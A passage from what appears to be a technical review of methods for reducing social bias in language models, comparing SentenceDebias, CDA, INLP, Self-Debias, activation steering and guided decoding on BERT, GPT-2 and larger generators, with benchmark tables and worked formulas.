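SentenceDebias left BERT's pseudo-perplexity almost unchanged but more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity. CDA and dropout also made GPT-2 worse at predicting text and BERT slightly better. CDA lowered BERT's stereotype score a little and raised GPT-2's. The increase was consistent across three training runs, which averaged 64.02 with a standard deviation of 0.26.

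The two GLUE columns let us compare one model on two kinds of task, which the contrast between BERT and GPT-2 does not. After SentenceDebias, GPT-2 was much worse at predicting text, which a generator does at every step, yet its average score on GLUE's understanding tasks fell only from 73.0 to 72.6. Meade and colleagues suggest that training on each task lets a model relearn what the edit removed. A generator used straight after the edit doesn't get that training. A team that tested its debiased model only on classification would therefore have missed most of the damage.

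However, GLUE measures accuracy, not fairness, and the comparison did not include a bias test on the finished classifiers. If further training restores useful information that an edit removed, it might also restore some of the bias.

### Evidence against a simple split

Several results in the same comparison suggest that methods built for classifiers' vectors can work on generators. SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's stereotype score by 6.6 points and BERT's by 0.9, so by that measure it worked much better on the generator. Part of GPT-2's drop may reflect damage to the model, because a model that guesses at random scores 50. However, GPT-2 still preferred a meaningful option to the unrelated one in 87.4% of items, compared with 91.0% before debiasing, so it was far from guessing.

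CrowS-Pairs gives the opposite result. SentenceDebias lowered the gender score from 57.25 to 52.29 for BERT and from 56.87 to 56.11 for GPT-2. The gender part of the test has only 262 sentence pairs, so these drops reflect a net change on 13 pairs for BERT and two for GPT-2. On the religion part, which has 105 pairs, SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's score from 62.86 to 35.24, far overshooting the target of 50 and leaving a preference for anti-stereotypes. Meade and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from either test alone.

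INLP had similar effects on BERT and GPT-2, but the BERT run used 80 classifiers and the GPT-2 run only 10, because larger numbers made GPT-2 unstable. It raised BERT's pseudo-perplexity by 38% and GPT-2's perplexity by 41%, and lowered their stereotype scores by 3.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. GPT-2 thus suffered about the same proportional harm with an eighth as many classifiers, which weakens these results as evidence that model type doesn't matter.

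ALBERT's results are the strongest objection to blaming left-to-right text generation for the damage, because ALBERT fills gaps as BERT does. CDA reduced the share of items in which ALBERT preferred a meaningful option from 89.8% to 77.1%, and dropout had almost the same effect. No other model lost as much from extra training on this measure. GPT-2, which writes from left to right, lost less than one point with either method.

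The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) measures bias in a model's sentence vectors. It checks, for example, whether the vectors of sentences with male words lie closer to those of sentences about careers than to those of sentences about family. A score of 0 means no association. GPT-2 had an average gender effect of 0.113 before any debiasing, and none of the six gender tests found a statistically significant bias, although StereoSet found plenty. After CDA, the effect was 0.480. INLP, by contrast, reduced BERT's effect from 0.620 to 0.204. SEAT found almost no bias in GPT-2 to begin with, so it can't show much about whether a method removes bias from that model.

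The SEAT figures also suggest that much of CDA's effect on GPT-2 may come from extra training on Wikipedia, with the swapped words adding little. Dropout also involves extra training on Wikipedia, and it gave GPT-2 a gender effect of 0.476, practically the same as CDA. The two methods reduced the race effect from 0.448 to 0.139 and 0.162, and the religion effect from 0.376 to 0.138 and 0.134. A run on unaltered Wikipedia with normal dropout could have settled whether the swapped words mattered, but the comparison doesn't include one.

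### How the training recipe changes the result for CDA

*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) tested CDA on BERT and GPT-2 again, with more training and five runs per method. It compared ordinary training, which adjusts every parameter, with adapter training, which keeps the original network fixed and adjusts only small added layers. These layers increased the number of parameters by less than 0.3%.

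| Gender debiasing with CDA | StereoSet: BERT | StereoSet: GPT-2 | Perplexity: BERT | Perplexity: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 60.28 | 62.65 | 5.17 | 29.67 |
| All parameters trained | 56.43 | 61.88 | 5.52 | 81.78 |
| Adapters only | 56.04 | 60.33 | 4.93 | 35.26 |

CDA lowered GPT-2's stereotype score here, although Meade and colleagues had found a rise, so it does not always raise the score in generators. The benefit was still larger for BERT in both rows. The models differed far more in how much their text prediction worsened. Training all the parameters made BERT 7% worse at predicting text but nearly tripled GPT-2's perplexity.

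Most of that rise in perplexity came from the choice of training text. GPT-2 had originally learned from long passages of varied web pages, while the CDA corpus consisted of single Wikipedia sentences. When Xie and Lukasiewicz varied the training text in single runs, perplexity rose to 80.5 with separate sentences, 56.5 with 1,024-token Wikipedia passages, and 38.3 with passages of the same length from a web collection similar to GPT-2's original data.

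On Wikipedia text, however, every method reduced stereotypes less with long examples than with single sentences, and training adapters on long examples even raised GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9 to 59.9. Xie and Lukasiewicz think this is because GPT-2's training averages the error over every token in an example, so one swapped word near the end of a long passage contributes little to the average. If they are right, long examples protect a generator's writing from the damage that short ones cause but weaken the effect of CDA, a tradeoff that BERT's developers can mostly avoid.

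Racial and religious bias were harder to reduce in both models. In three of eight combinations of model, type of bias and test, none of the methods that train only a few extra parameters reduced bias by a statistically significant amount. The word lists are one likely reason. The list for race has just six groups, such as "black, caucasian, asian", and "black" has other meanings, so a program that follows the list could change "black coffee" to "caucasian coffee".

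The same tables show that SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's perplexity for all three types of bias, by 92% for gender, 84% for religion and 16% for race, while BERT's pseudo-perplexity rose by about 1% or less each time. This is the most consistent difference between the two models in either comparison.

### Self-Debias and the reverse problem

Self-Debias, which came from work on text generation, did best overall. It improved the stereotype score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and bias on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and the exception on both was gender in ALBERT. It also raised GPT-2's perplexity less than any other method, by 6%, although it raised BERT's by 23%.

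Self-Debias can't help a fine-tuned classifier because it changes only the probabilities of words, not the model's parameters or vectors. An occupation classifier built on BERT discards those probabilities and adds its own output layer with 28 labels, so the correction doesn't affect it. This is why the GLUE columns are empty for Self-Debias. Neither method transfers to the other's use. SentenceDebias suits models that a developer will train further for classification, while Self-Debias suits models whose word probabilities are used directly. This distinction differs from the one between understanding and generation, because a chat model that answers "hire" or "reject" also chooses a word, and a developer with access to its probabilities could reweight them in the same way.

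Schick and colleagues tested their method on free text, but they measured toxicity, not differences between groups. They gave GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) 1,225 prompts known to lead models to produce toxic text. An automatic classifier flagged 39.4% of the continuations without debiasing, averaged over six attributes such as threats and profanity. This fell to 28.8% with λ = 10 and 17.6% with λ = 100, while perplexity rose from 17.5 to 17.6 and 21.4, respectively. For a sample of 100 prompts, human raters flagged about half as many continuations with debiasing as without it, and found the text no less fluent.

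When Schick and colleagues tested gap-filling models, overall CrowS-Pairs scores fell by 3.3 to 6.7 points in two sizes of BERT and in RoBERTa, but the score for sexual orientation got worse in all three, rising from 67.9 to 77.4 in the smaller BERT. They point to pairs in which one sentence says that gay men can't be trusted and the other says the same of straight men. Both sentences discriminate, so the prefix makes both more probable and provides no clear basis for favoring either.

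*Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (Morabito, Kabbara and Emami, 2023) tests whether Self-Debias works for the reason its designers give. The researchers reasoned that if the model uses the description in the prefix, reversing the description should reverse the effect. A prefix announcing "polite, respectful, or reasonable language" would make Self-Debias suppress polite words, and the text should become more toxic. They tested this on GPT-2 Large with 1,200 provocative openings and λ = 100.

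| Description in the prefix | Average share of flagged text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No Self-Debias | 22.2% | – |
| Original (rude, hateful and so on) | 9.7% | −56% |
| Opposite (polite, respectful and so on) | 13.0% | −42% |
| Random letters | 15.8% | −29% |
| Blank | 19.0% | −14% |

Every prefix reduced toxicity, including the one that should have increased it. The original wording worked best, so the description contributes something, but about half of the reduction occurred with random letters too. This may be because any odd prefix shifts the probabilities, and the program then penalises some of the words the model would normally favour. After a provocative opening, many of those words are toxic.

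Morabito and colleagues measured toxicity, not stereotypes, so their result doesn't directly overturn the scores from the earlier comparison, but it does make them harder to interpret. If part of the effect comes from disturbing the probabilities at random, that alone would move a stereotype score towards 50. They also tried putting a plain instruction ("Be positive, polite, respectful" and so on) before the opening. With GPT-3, this reduced flagged text from 11.9% to 7.2%, and the opposite instruction raised it to 32.6%, as expected. GPT-2 failed the reversal test with instructions too, which suggests that the problem was partly the older model's poor use of descriptions of any kind.

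The comparison by Meade and colleagues has a larger gap, because they never had GPT-2 generate text and so nobody rated stories from the debiased models. Their results therefore compare two kinds of model more than two kinds of task. The models were also roughly a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, which already existed.

### Ten larger generators

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested ten autoregressive models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from seven families that include Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They used four methods:

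- Logit Steering finds a bias direction from contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is" and subtracts it from the vectors at the next-to-last layer. Despite its name, it is close to SentenceDebias.
- Activation Patching does the same at the last five layers.
- BiasEdit trains small networks to calculate changes to the model's weights, so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally probable.
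- Prompt Debiasing puts an instruction to avoid stereotypes, with examples, before the text.

Each method targeted gender, race, religion or profession, which gave 160 experiments. The researchers then measured all four kinds of bias each time, using the StereoSet items in which the model ranks whole follow-up sentences. Their main measure combines the stereotype score (SS) with the language modelling score (LMS), the percentage of items in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one:

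ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72, and a perfect model gets 100.

The targeted bias improved significantly on this measure in 20.6% of the experiments, while untargeted biases became significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 measurements. Methods aimed at race, for example, lowered the score for race by 1.70 points on average and the score for profession by 3.20, slightly more than the 3.16 from methods aimed at profession. Chand and colleagues attribute the spillover to entanglement, meaning that a model learns about religion, ethnicity, gender and work from the same texts, so an edit to one disturbs the others.

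The two headline percentages are hard to compare directly because one counts improvements and the other counts deterioration. Some untargeted biases also improved, but the paper gives no overall rate for these improvements. Religion showed the largest changes in both directions, but it has only 78 items, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

The success rates by method matter more for whether debiasing methods transfer across model types. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, Prompt Debiasing in 45%, Activation Patching in 42.5% and Logit Steering in 35%. Random changes would lower the scores about half the time, and the two projection methods did no better. This is fairly strong evidence that subtracting a single direction near the end of the network, a technique first used on word vectors, doesn't reliably reduce stereotypes in newer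 generators. It is weaker evidence about more careful projections such as LEACE, which the study did not include.

BiasEdit had the advantage of training on StereoSet examples, so its lead may not carry over to other material. Its results also varied most between models, and in one run the language modelling score fell by more than 20%. Prompt Debiasing was at a disadvantage because most of the ten models had not been trained to follow instructions.

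ICAT can also miss serious damage. By this formula, GPT-2's score in the earlier comparison would rise from 68.0 to 76.9 after SentenceDebias, even though the method doubled the model's perplexity. Ranking a sensible sentence above one about something unrelated is easy, so a model can still do it after its predictions of ordinary text have become much worse. The methods in the newer study may therefore do more damage than its figures suggest.

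### Comparisons on instruction-tuned models

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven earlier debiasing methods on three models, with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, that had been trained to follow instructions, as most models in use today are. Its main tests were still closed: CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, multiple-choice questions, and sentences in which the model works out whom a pronoun refers to.

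The researchers also tested their own methods, based on techniques psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, imagines a person who defies it and adds concrete details about that person. The researchers applied these methods through examples in the prompt, training, or guided revision, in which the model answers and then uses the steps to revise its answer. The two versions of guided revision, with and without training, had the two best average ranks on all three models. Training alone gave small, uneven reductions in bias.

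The old trade-off between bias scores and ability persisted. Two earlier methods, BiasEdit and DebiasLLMs, reached similarly low bias scores on some models, but only with much lower accuracy on reasoning tests. Raj and colleagues suggest that such methods may lower bias by making the model give vague answers or refuse to answer. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether their own methods changed how a model handles social cues or only taught it to produce answers that score well.

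Not every form of revision helps. *Self-Debias* (2026), whose method is unrelated to the 2021 method of the same name, also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smallest of those three models. Simply prompting the model to correct itself lowered its average score by 9.5 points. After training that included practice in self-correction, the average rose from 52.3 to 81.5, and further correction helped. The two papers used different tests, so their results don't strictly conflict, but a developer can't assume that asking a model to check its answer for bias will make the answer fairer.

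Debiasing remains weakest in free text. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) examined prompts that give a model a personality, again on three instruction-tuned models. The prompts left bias in question answering unchanged or made it worse. In open-ended writing, they changed the overall tone without consistently narrowing the gaps in sentiment between groups.

Raj and colleagues also had models continue open-ended prompts, but they based their ranking of the methods on the closed tests and did not test dialogue. Guided revision's top ranks are therefore evidence about how models choose between given answers, and don't establish whether guided revision makes a long reply or a story fairer.

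## Attempts to adapt classifier methods to text generation

When researchers apply methods built for classifiers' vectors to GPT-2 unchanged, the model often gets much worse at predicting text. To try to limit this damage, Liang and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes gender from a classifier's vectors, by varying how strongly it acts from one token to the next. They also asked people to rate text that GPT-2 wrote with and without the method, which Meade and colleagues did not do in their comparison.

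### Projection at every step

For an occupation classifier, a developer multiplies each biography's vector by INLP's projection matrix P once and then retrains the last layer. A generator produces a new context vector after every token and is expensive to retrain, so autoregressive INLP (A-INLP) leaves the model's weights alone and applies P at every step:

p̂(w | c) = exp(e(w) · P f(c)) / Σᵥ exp(e(v) · P f(c))

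Here c is the text so far, f(c) is its vector and e(w) is the vector of a candidate token. The program then mixes the result with the model's original probabilities, p*:

p(w | c) = α p̂(w | c) + (1 − α) p*(w | c)

With α = 0 nothing changes, and α = 1 is plain INLP at every step. A developer can fix α in advance or let the program choose it for each token, which requires a list of words that carry gender. Liang and colleagues took pairs such as "he" and "she", found the directions along which their word vectors differ, and listed the 500 words that lie furthest along them. "Captain" and "president" came out as male, "diva" and "pregnant" as female. If V′ is the set of likely next tokens that are also on the list, then

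α = Σ p*(w | c) q(w) / Σ p*(w | c), with both sums over V′

where q(w) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how gendered the word is.

Suppose the text so far is "The woman at the hospital worked as a", and only "nurse", "doctor" or "clerk" can follow. Each vector has two numbers, the first of which carries gender. The context vector is (0.5, 1), and the words have the vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). Their scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which softmax converts into probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. P sets the first number of the context vector to 0, so "nurse" and "doctor" both score 1 and the debiased probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If q is 0.8 for "nurse" and 0.4 for "doctor", and "clerk" is not on the list, then

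α = (0.63 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.4) / (0.63 + 0.23) = 0.69

and the final probability of "nurse" is 0.69 × 0.42 + 0.31 × 0.63 = 0.49. "Doctor" rises to 0.36 and "clerk" to 0.15. For the same sentence about a man, with a context vector of (−0.5, 1), "nurse" goes from 0.23 to 0.33. The gap between the two sentences shrinks from 40 points to 16.

Liang and colleagues intended α to be large when many of the likely words are sensitive. But the formula divides by the sensitive words' total probability, so α depends on how gendered those words are, regardless of how likely the model is to pick one. If "nurse" were the only sensitive candidate, α would be 0.8 whether "nurse" had a probability of 0.9 or 0.01.

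The word list was also a problem because GPT-2's own word vectors placed "the" and "of" among the words most associated with men, so the method would have acted on them. The researchers switched to GloVe, an older set of word vectors, which produced a better list but has no entries for many of the word fragments in GPT-2's vocabulary.

### Finding gender in unfinished sentences

P can remove only the gender information that the classifiers used to build it can detect. A biography classifier reads the whole biography, but a generator may have to continue a context of only three words, on any subject. Liang and colleagues first trained a classifier on short templates like "The woman worked as". They then added sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, television dialogue and spoken reviews, and finally the beginnings of such sentences. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on each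 kind of text. There were three classes, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Training data | Templates | Real sentences | Partial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 91.4% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| Templates and real sentences | 87.8% | 61.2% | 60.4% |
| Templates, real and partial sentences | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.5% |

A classifier used to detect gender in GPT-2's vectors scored 91.4% on templates, but it had mostly learned how gender appears in templates. Even the best version misclassified more than a third of real sentences.

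Training the gender classifier harder creates a different problem, because real sentences about women and men also differ in topic. If the classifier uses those differences, P removes the topic along with the gender. More rounds of projection made the text fairer but worsened language modelling. Ravfogel and colleagues could limit this problem on biographies by training each gender classifier within a single occupation, but open-ended text has no such label to hold constant.

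### What happened to GPT-2's text

Full projection, with α = 1, gave the best fairness but the worst language modelling. In GPT-2, the scores of different tokens are close together, so a small change to the context vector can reorder them. Liang and colleagues saw rare, irrelevant words become likely while sensible ones became less likely. They addressed this by mixing in the original probabilities.

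In the test for global bias, GPT-2 continued two sets of templates, one about how others regard a person and one about occupations. A classifier then rated the regard each text showed for the person it described. The table gives the difference between texts about women and texts about men in the share that received each rating, so 0.160 means 16 percentage points.

| Templates | Rating | GPT-2 | A-INLP |
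|---|---|---|---|
| How others regard the person | Negative | 0.160 | 0.003 |
| | Neutral | 0.134 | 0.000 |
| | Positive | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Occupation | Negative | 0.084 | 0.034 |
| | Neutral | 0.088 | 0.046 |
| | Positive | 0.004 | 0.012 |

These are large reductions, except for the positive gap on occupations, which rose slightly from almost zero. But the templates come from the same source as the simple sentences that trained the gender classifier, so the method should do best on them. On real sentences, bias was much harder to detect and reduce. The figures also give only the gaps, so it is unclear whether the texts about women became less negative or the texts about men became more negative.

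Human raters saw much less improvement. Five people rated texts about religious groups from 1 to 5, and the average for fairness rose from 3.93 to 4.00 while the average for clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93. The average difference in fairness ratings between groups improved more, falling from 0.74 to 0.59. The paper reports no such ratings for gender. On StereoSet's gender items, the stereotype score fell from 62.67 to 60.56 at best, about the same as Meade and colleagues got from plain INLP.

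Once A-INLP had replaced the first sensitive word in a text, the rest showed much less bias even without further correction. For example, GPT-2 continued "The muslim earned money by" with a story about butchering neighbours. With the first sensitive word changed, the sentence was about marrying into a rich family, and the text that followed was not violent. The evidence is examples rather than counts, but it fits the way a generator, unlike a classifier, builds on its own earlier words.

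### The same method on a classifier and a generator

In *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (2022), He, Wang and colleagues tested another selective method on both kinds of task. They trained one network to find words that reveal the protected attribute and another to find words the task requires. A penalty discourages the second network from relying on words that reveal the attribute too strongly. In a biography, for example, "professor" hints at gender, so the classifier learns to rely on "NYU" and "teaches" instead.

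On the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, this method reduced the gap in true-positive rates between women and men from 0.184 to 0.054, while accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 79.6%. Both results were better than those of INLP with BERT vectors.

For generation, GPT-2 continued prompts from Wikipedia articles about Americans of four racial groups, and the method hid some of the prompt's words from the model. A separate classifier then tried to identify the group from the text. It was right 62% of the time both with and without debiasing. Still, He and colleagues describe their method as the best at reducing bias in this test.

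The way bias was measured may partly explain the null result for the generator. The classifier identified the group in 63% of the original human-written texts, and a text can make someone's race clear without being unfair. The experiments also covered different attributes, race for the generator and gender for the biographies. Still, the same algorithm had a large effect on a classifier and no measurable effect on a generator, which is rare direct evidence about whether debiasing methods transfer between the two.

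### Adversarial training for summaries

Adversarial training became common in image classification. A program finds the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then trains on the changed image with the original label. Text is harder to adjust because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Researchers have queried text classifiers many times to find word swaps that cause errors, but each query requires a generator to produce a whole text.

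Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, avoided the search by changing vectors instead of words. They used BART and Flan-T5, summarisation models with two parts. An encoder turns the article into vectors, and a decoder writes the summary from them one token at a time. During training, the program changes the encoder's output e to

e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

where L is the model's error on the reference summary. With ε = 0.01, every number in the vectors moves by 0.01 in whichever direction makes that summary less likely. The model then learns to write the same summary anyway. The hope is that a model which ignores small disturbances will also pay less attention to irrelevant details such as a person's name. This requires no list of gendered words and no group labels.

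The main test used an existing dataset of articles whose creators had replaced people's names with names typical of other countries. Gupta and colleagues counted how often a summary stated a nationality that contradicted the article. With BART, the overall rate fell from 5.61% to 1.76%, and the rate for Asian names fell from 13.41% to 4.42%. Extra training on paraphrased articles reduced the overall rate only to 3.96%. Flan-T5 had little room to improve, and its rate went from 0.76% to 0.72%.

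Both models' summaries got worse. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 43.45 to 40.02 for BART and from 39.99 to 37.86 for Flan-T5. Despite this loss of quality, Flan-T5's bias barely decreased.

A summary of an article has a right answer for nationality, so bias here is an error that researchers can count, as with an occupation classifier. The other test had no such answer. It concerned political slant in news summaries and added up the emotional strength of the words in each summary. Flan-T5's results show what happens as the disturbance grows:

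| Strength (ε) | ROUGE-1 | Emotional strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.45 |

The setting in the last row gives the best score for slant but a nearly useless summary. Because the score is a sum over words, it can also improve just because the summary is shorter. Gupta and colleagues chose 0.01 as the compromise. They left decoder-only models, which include most chat models, to future work because those models have no separate encoder output to disturb.

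### Steering towards a dialect

Activation steering, which can be used on decoder-only models, adds a direction to a model's internal vectors while the model runs, whereas INLP removes directions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies steering to six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. All six tended to assign a higher probability to Standard American English, even after text in African American English (AAE). After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of them gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room".

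The researchers built 17,479 matched sets of sentences from real tweets in AAE. For each layer l of a model, they averaged the difference between the vectors for the AAE and standard versions of 7,000 texts and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a dialect direction v. To choose the layers, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the AAE words in a text, restored the undisturbed vectors at one layer, and measured how far this moved the model back towards AAE. The four layers with the largest effect received the edit at every token:

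h′ = h + β wₗ vₗ

Here h is the original vector, β is the overall strength, and the weights wₗ add up to 1 and are larger for layers with larger effects.

The table compares the original models with the steered ones on 2,000 test pairs. The matching columns show how often a model chose the continuation in the same dialect as the context. The last column shows how often a model gave the AAE and standard versions of a post the same sentiment label. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added parameters, was the strongest of the alternatives.

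| Model | Matches AAE: original, LoRA, steered | Matches standard English: original, steered | Same label: original, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3%, 45.1%, 58.3% | 89.1%, 88.7% | 74%, 86% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6%, 42.7%, 56.9% | 79.7%, 78.2% | 73%, 77% |
| Mistral | 29.5%, 41.6%, 50.1% | 88.6%, 88.4% | 79%, 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8%, 50.9%, 66.2% | 75.5%, 72.6% | 55%, 63% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9%, 51.8%, 61.0% | 82.9%, 83.3% | 80%, 85% |
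| Llama-3.1 | 41.3%, 53.7%, 65.4% | 88.6%, 87.7% | 51%, 65% |

Choosing a continuation and labelling sentiment are both understanding tasks, but the study also tested freely generated text. Three native speakers of AAE compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which model had been steered. The steered model's text matched the dialect better in 73.0% of their judgements, and the original model's did in 9.8%. They marked AAE as exaggerated in 5.1% of the steered model's texts and 35.2% of the original model's, so steering had not produced a caricature. The raters belonged to the research team, which is a weakness even though the ratings were blind.

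The same edit therefore improved both a model's labelling and its text generation. This is better evidence of success in text generation than A-INLP's ratings, but the goal was narrower. Matching a writer's dialect is a matter of style, which a single direction may capture well. The study did not examine whether the models wrote more favourably about people who speak AAE.

The right strength again varied by model. At β = 1, Phi-4 matched AAE 70.4% of the time on the validation data, but the rate at which it matched standard English fell from 89.1% to 68.1%. Llama-3.1 showed hardly any loss at the same strength.

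### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited generative models but tested them on hiring decisions. The models received résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender and answered whether to interview the candidate. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple prompts. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

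The researchers explain why older erasure methods fit these models poorly. Those methods mostly edited one summary vector per text, using a label for each vector. A decoder-only model has a vector for every token at every layer, and nobody has labelled each token for race. Karvonen and Marks therefore labelled whole texts, averaged the vectors over all their tokens, and took the difference between the two groups' averages. After rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1 for each attribute. They then replaced every vector v with

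v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores along u. Suppose the averages are 11 and 9. The edit sets every vector's score to 10, so the groups no longer differ, but the score stays in the range that later layers are used to. Setting it to 0, as a plain projection does, would give those layers a value they may never have met in training.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test on four open models, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 points for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3.

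These are strong results for an understanding task, but they don't show that the same models would write fairer reference letters. The researchers say that their edit aims to change decisions and may not remove stereotypes from the model.

### Which changes made the methods work

In A-INLP's own results, the clearest support is for applying the projection selectively. On StereoSet's religion items, GPT-2 preferred a meaningful option 88.5% of the time. With one version of P, full projection lowered this to 82.8%, while the selective method kept it at 89.1%. The selective method also lowered the stereotype score more, from 58.0 to 54.6, compared with 55.9 for full projection. For global bias, choosing α separately for each token worked better than any fixed value.

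However, Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer with no such restraint and did little harm to most models, perhaps because they changed only one direction per attribute. The gender version of A-INLP trained 80 classifiers in turn and so removed at least 80 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's vectors. Editing selectively probably matters most when each edit is destructive.

Setting the scores to the midpoint rather than to zero also seems to have mattered. In early trials, zero worked for two models but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found something similar in Gemma 2B, which favoured White and Asian applicants. They located 500 dimensions that encoded race and either removed them or replaced them with their average over many applicants. In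 hiring, averaging lowered their bias score from 8.55 to 5.31, while removal lowered it to 0 because the model then rejected everyone.

Choosing layers by tracing helped with dialect, but less than the method's design might suggest. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that using four randomly chosen layers reduced the models' overall preference for standard English 30% to 70% as much as using the traced layers. Only the random layers were weighted equally, so some of the remaining difference may come from the weighting.

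The evidence is weakest for training on partial text. It raised the gender classifier's accuracy on partial sentences by 2 points, compared with nearly 8 for adding real sentences. Liang and colleagues found that only the classifier trained on all three kinds of text worked well enough on real sentences, but they don't report how much the partial text alone improved GPT-2's writing.

Variety in the training text may not be enough either, if a model represents an attribute differently in different settings. Karvonen and Marks found their directions in short synthetic texts, but the edit still worked on real résumés. Nguyen and Tan's dimensions in Gemma 2B were less reliable. When they presented the same kind of application as a bulleted list instead of prose, averaging those dimensions cut the acceptance rate from 41% to under 4%. A company can test a hiring tool on the one format it uses,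 but a chat model's developer can't test every kind of text users will request.

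## Methods that correct text while it is being written

Some methods check the text as the generator writes it and adjust the choice of the next word. The correction can therefore depend on what the user has asked for, whereas a developer who edits a model's vectors must choose the edit before anyone uses the model. Many of these methods use a classifier to steer the generator, and any bias in that classifier can affect the text.

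In guided decoding, a second model (the guide) rates how acceptable the text would be if the generator added a particular token. The program multiplies each token's probability by its rating and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p̃(w | c) = p(w | c) · r(c, w) / Σᵥ p(v | c) · r(c, v)

Here c is the text so far and r is the rating, from 0 to 1. Suppose the text is "The refugees next door are", and the generator gives "trouble" a probability of 0.6 and "friendly" 0.4. If the guide rates them 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.18 and 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives new probabilities of one third and two thirds.

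By Bayes' rule, the formula gives the generator's own distribution over acceptable texts if r is the true probability that a text with this beginning will turn out acceptable. But the guide has to predict that probability from an unfinished sentence. A developer can strengthen the correction by raising the ratings to a power ω. With ω = 3, the probability of "trouble" falls to about 5%.

The early methods differ mainly in where the ratings come from. FUDGE (2021) trains a small classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will meet a condition. GeDi (2020) uses a second, smaller language model. DExperts (2021) uses two, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text, and multiplies the generator's probability for each token by the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's. PPLM (2020) instead adjusts the generator's internal vectors at each step in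 the direction that makes a toxicity classifier rate the text as less toxic. The closely related Self-Debias compares the generator's probabilities with and without a prefix that encourages biased text.

Most of this work aimed to reduce toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language. Toxicity is a property of a single text, whereas social bias is a difference between texts about different groups. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, treat both with one formula. Their method, UDDIA, tries to minimise

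Σₐ p(a) · KL( p(w | a) ‖ p(w) )

where a is an attribute's value, such as "woman" or "man", and p(a) is a weight that the developer chooses. With equal weights, the minimum is the average of the two groups' word distributions. With nearly all the weight on "non-toxic", it is the non-toxic distribution. For gender, the program rates tokens by how closely their vectors line up with directions derived from lists of gendered words. When the likely next words favour one gender by more than a set threshold, it adjusts a small set of the generator's parameters before choosing the word.

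The researchers compared UDDIA with older methods on 175 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences. Each opening mentioned a woman or a man, and the researchers made a copy of it with the gender swapped. The second column gives the share of openings for which a model produced at least one toxic continuation. The gaps are differences between the two versions.

| Method | Toxic | Perplexity | Perplexity gap | Toxicity gap | Seconds per token |
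|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 71.4% | 24.6 | 5.5 | 20.6 | 0.05 |
| A-INLP | 36.0% | 87.0 | 25.1 | 35.4 | 0.06 |
| Self-Debias | 60.0% | 28.1 | 4.4 | 29.7 | 0.05 |
| PPLM | 70.9% | 35.0 | 10.5 | 27.4 | 1.40 |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 30.8 | 6.3 | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| UDDIA | 10.0% | 22.7 | 3.1 | 15.4 | 0.70 |

DExperts made the text much less toxic but hardly changed the gaps between women and men. A-INLP, which projects gender out of the context vector at every step, widened both gaps and more than tripled perplexity. On prompts more like those it was designed for, it had raised the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2 by 62%. Yang and colleagues suggest that its projection matrix doesn't generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

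UDDIA did best on every measure except speed. Its perplexity is low partly because the program discards any text that exceeds a perplexity limit and tries again with a weaker correction. In a separate test of the detoxifying version, human raters found its text slightly less fluent than GPT-2's (3.77 against 3.86 out of 5).

### How the guide's errors reach the text

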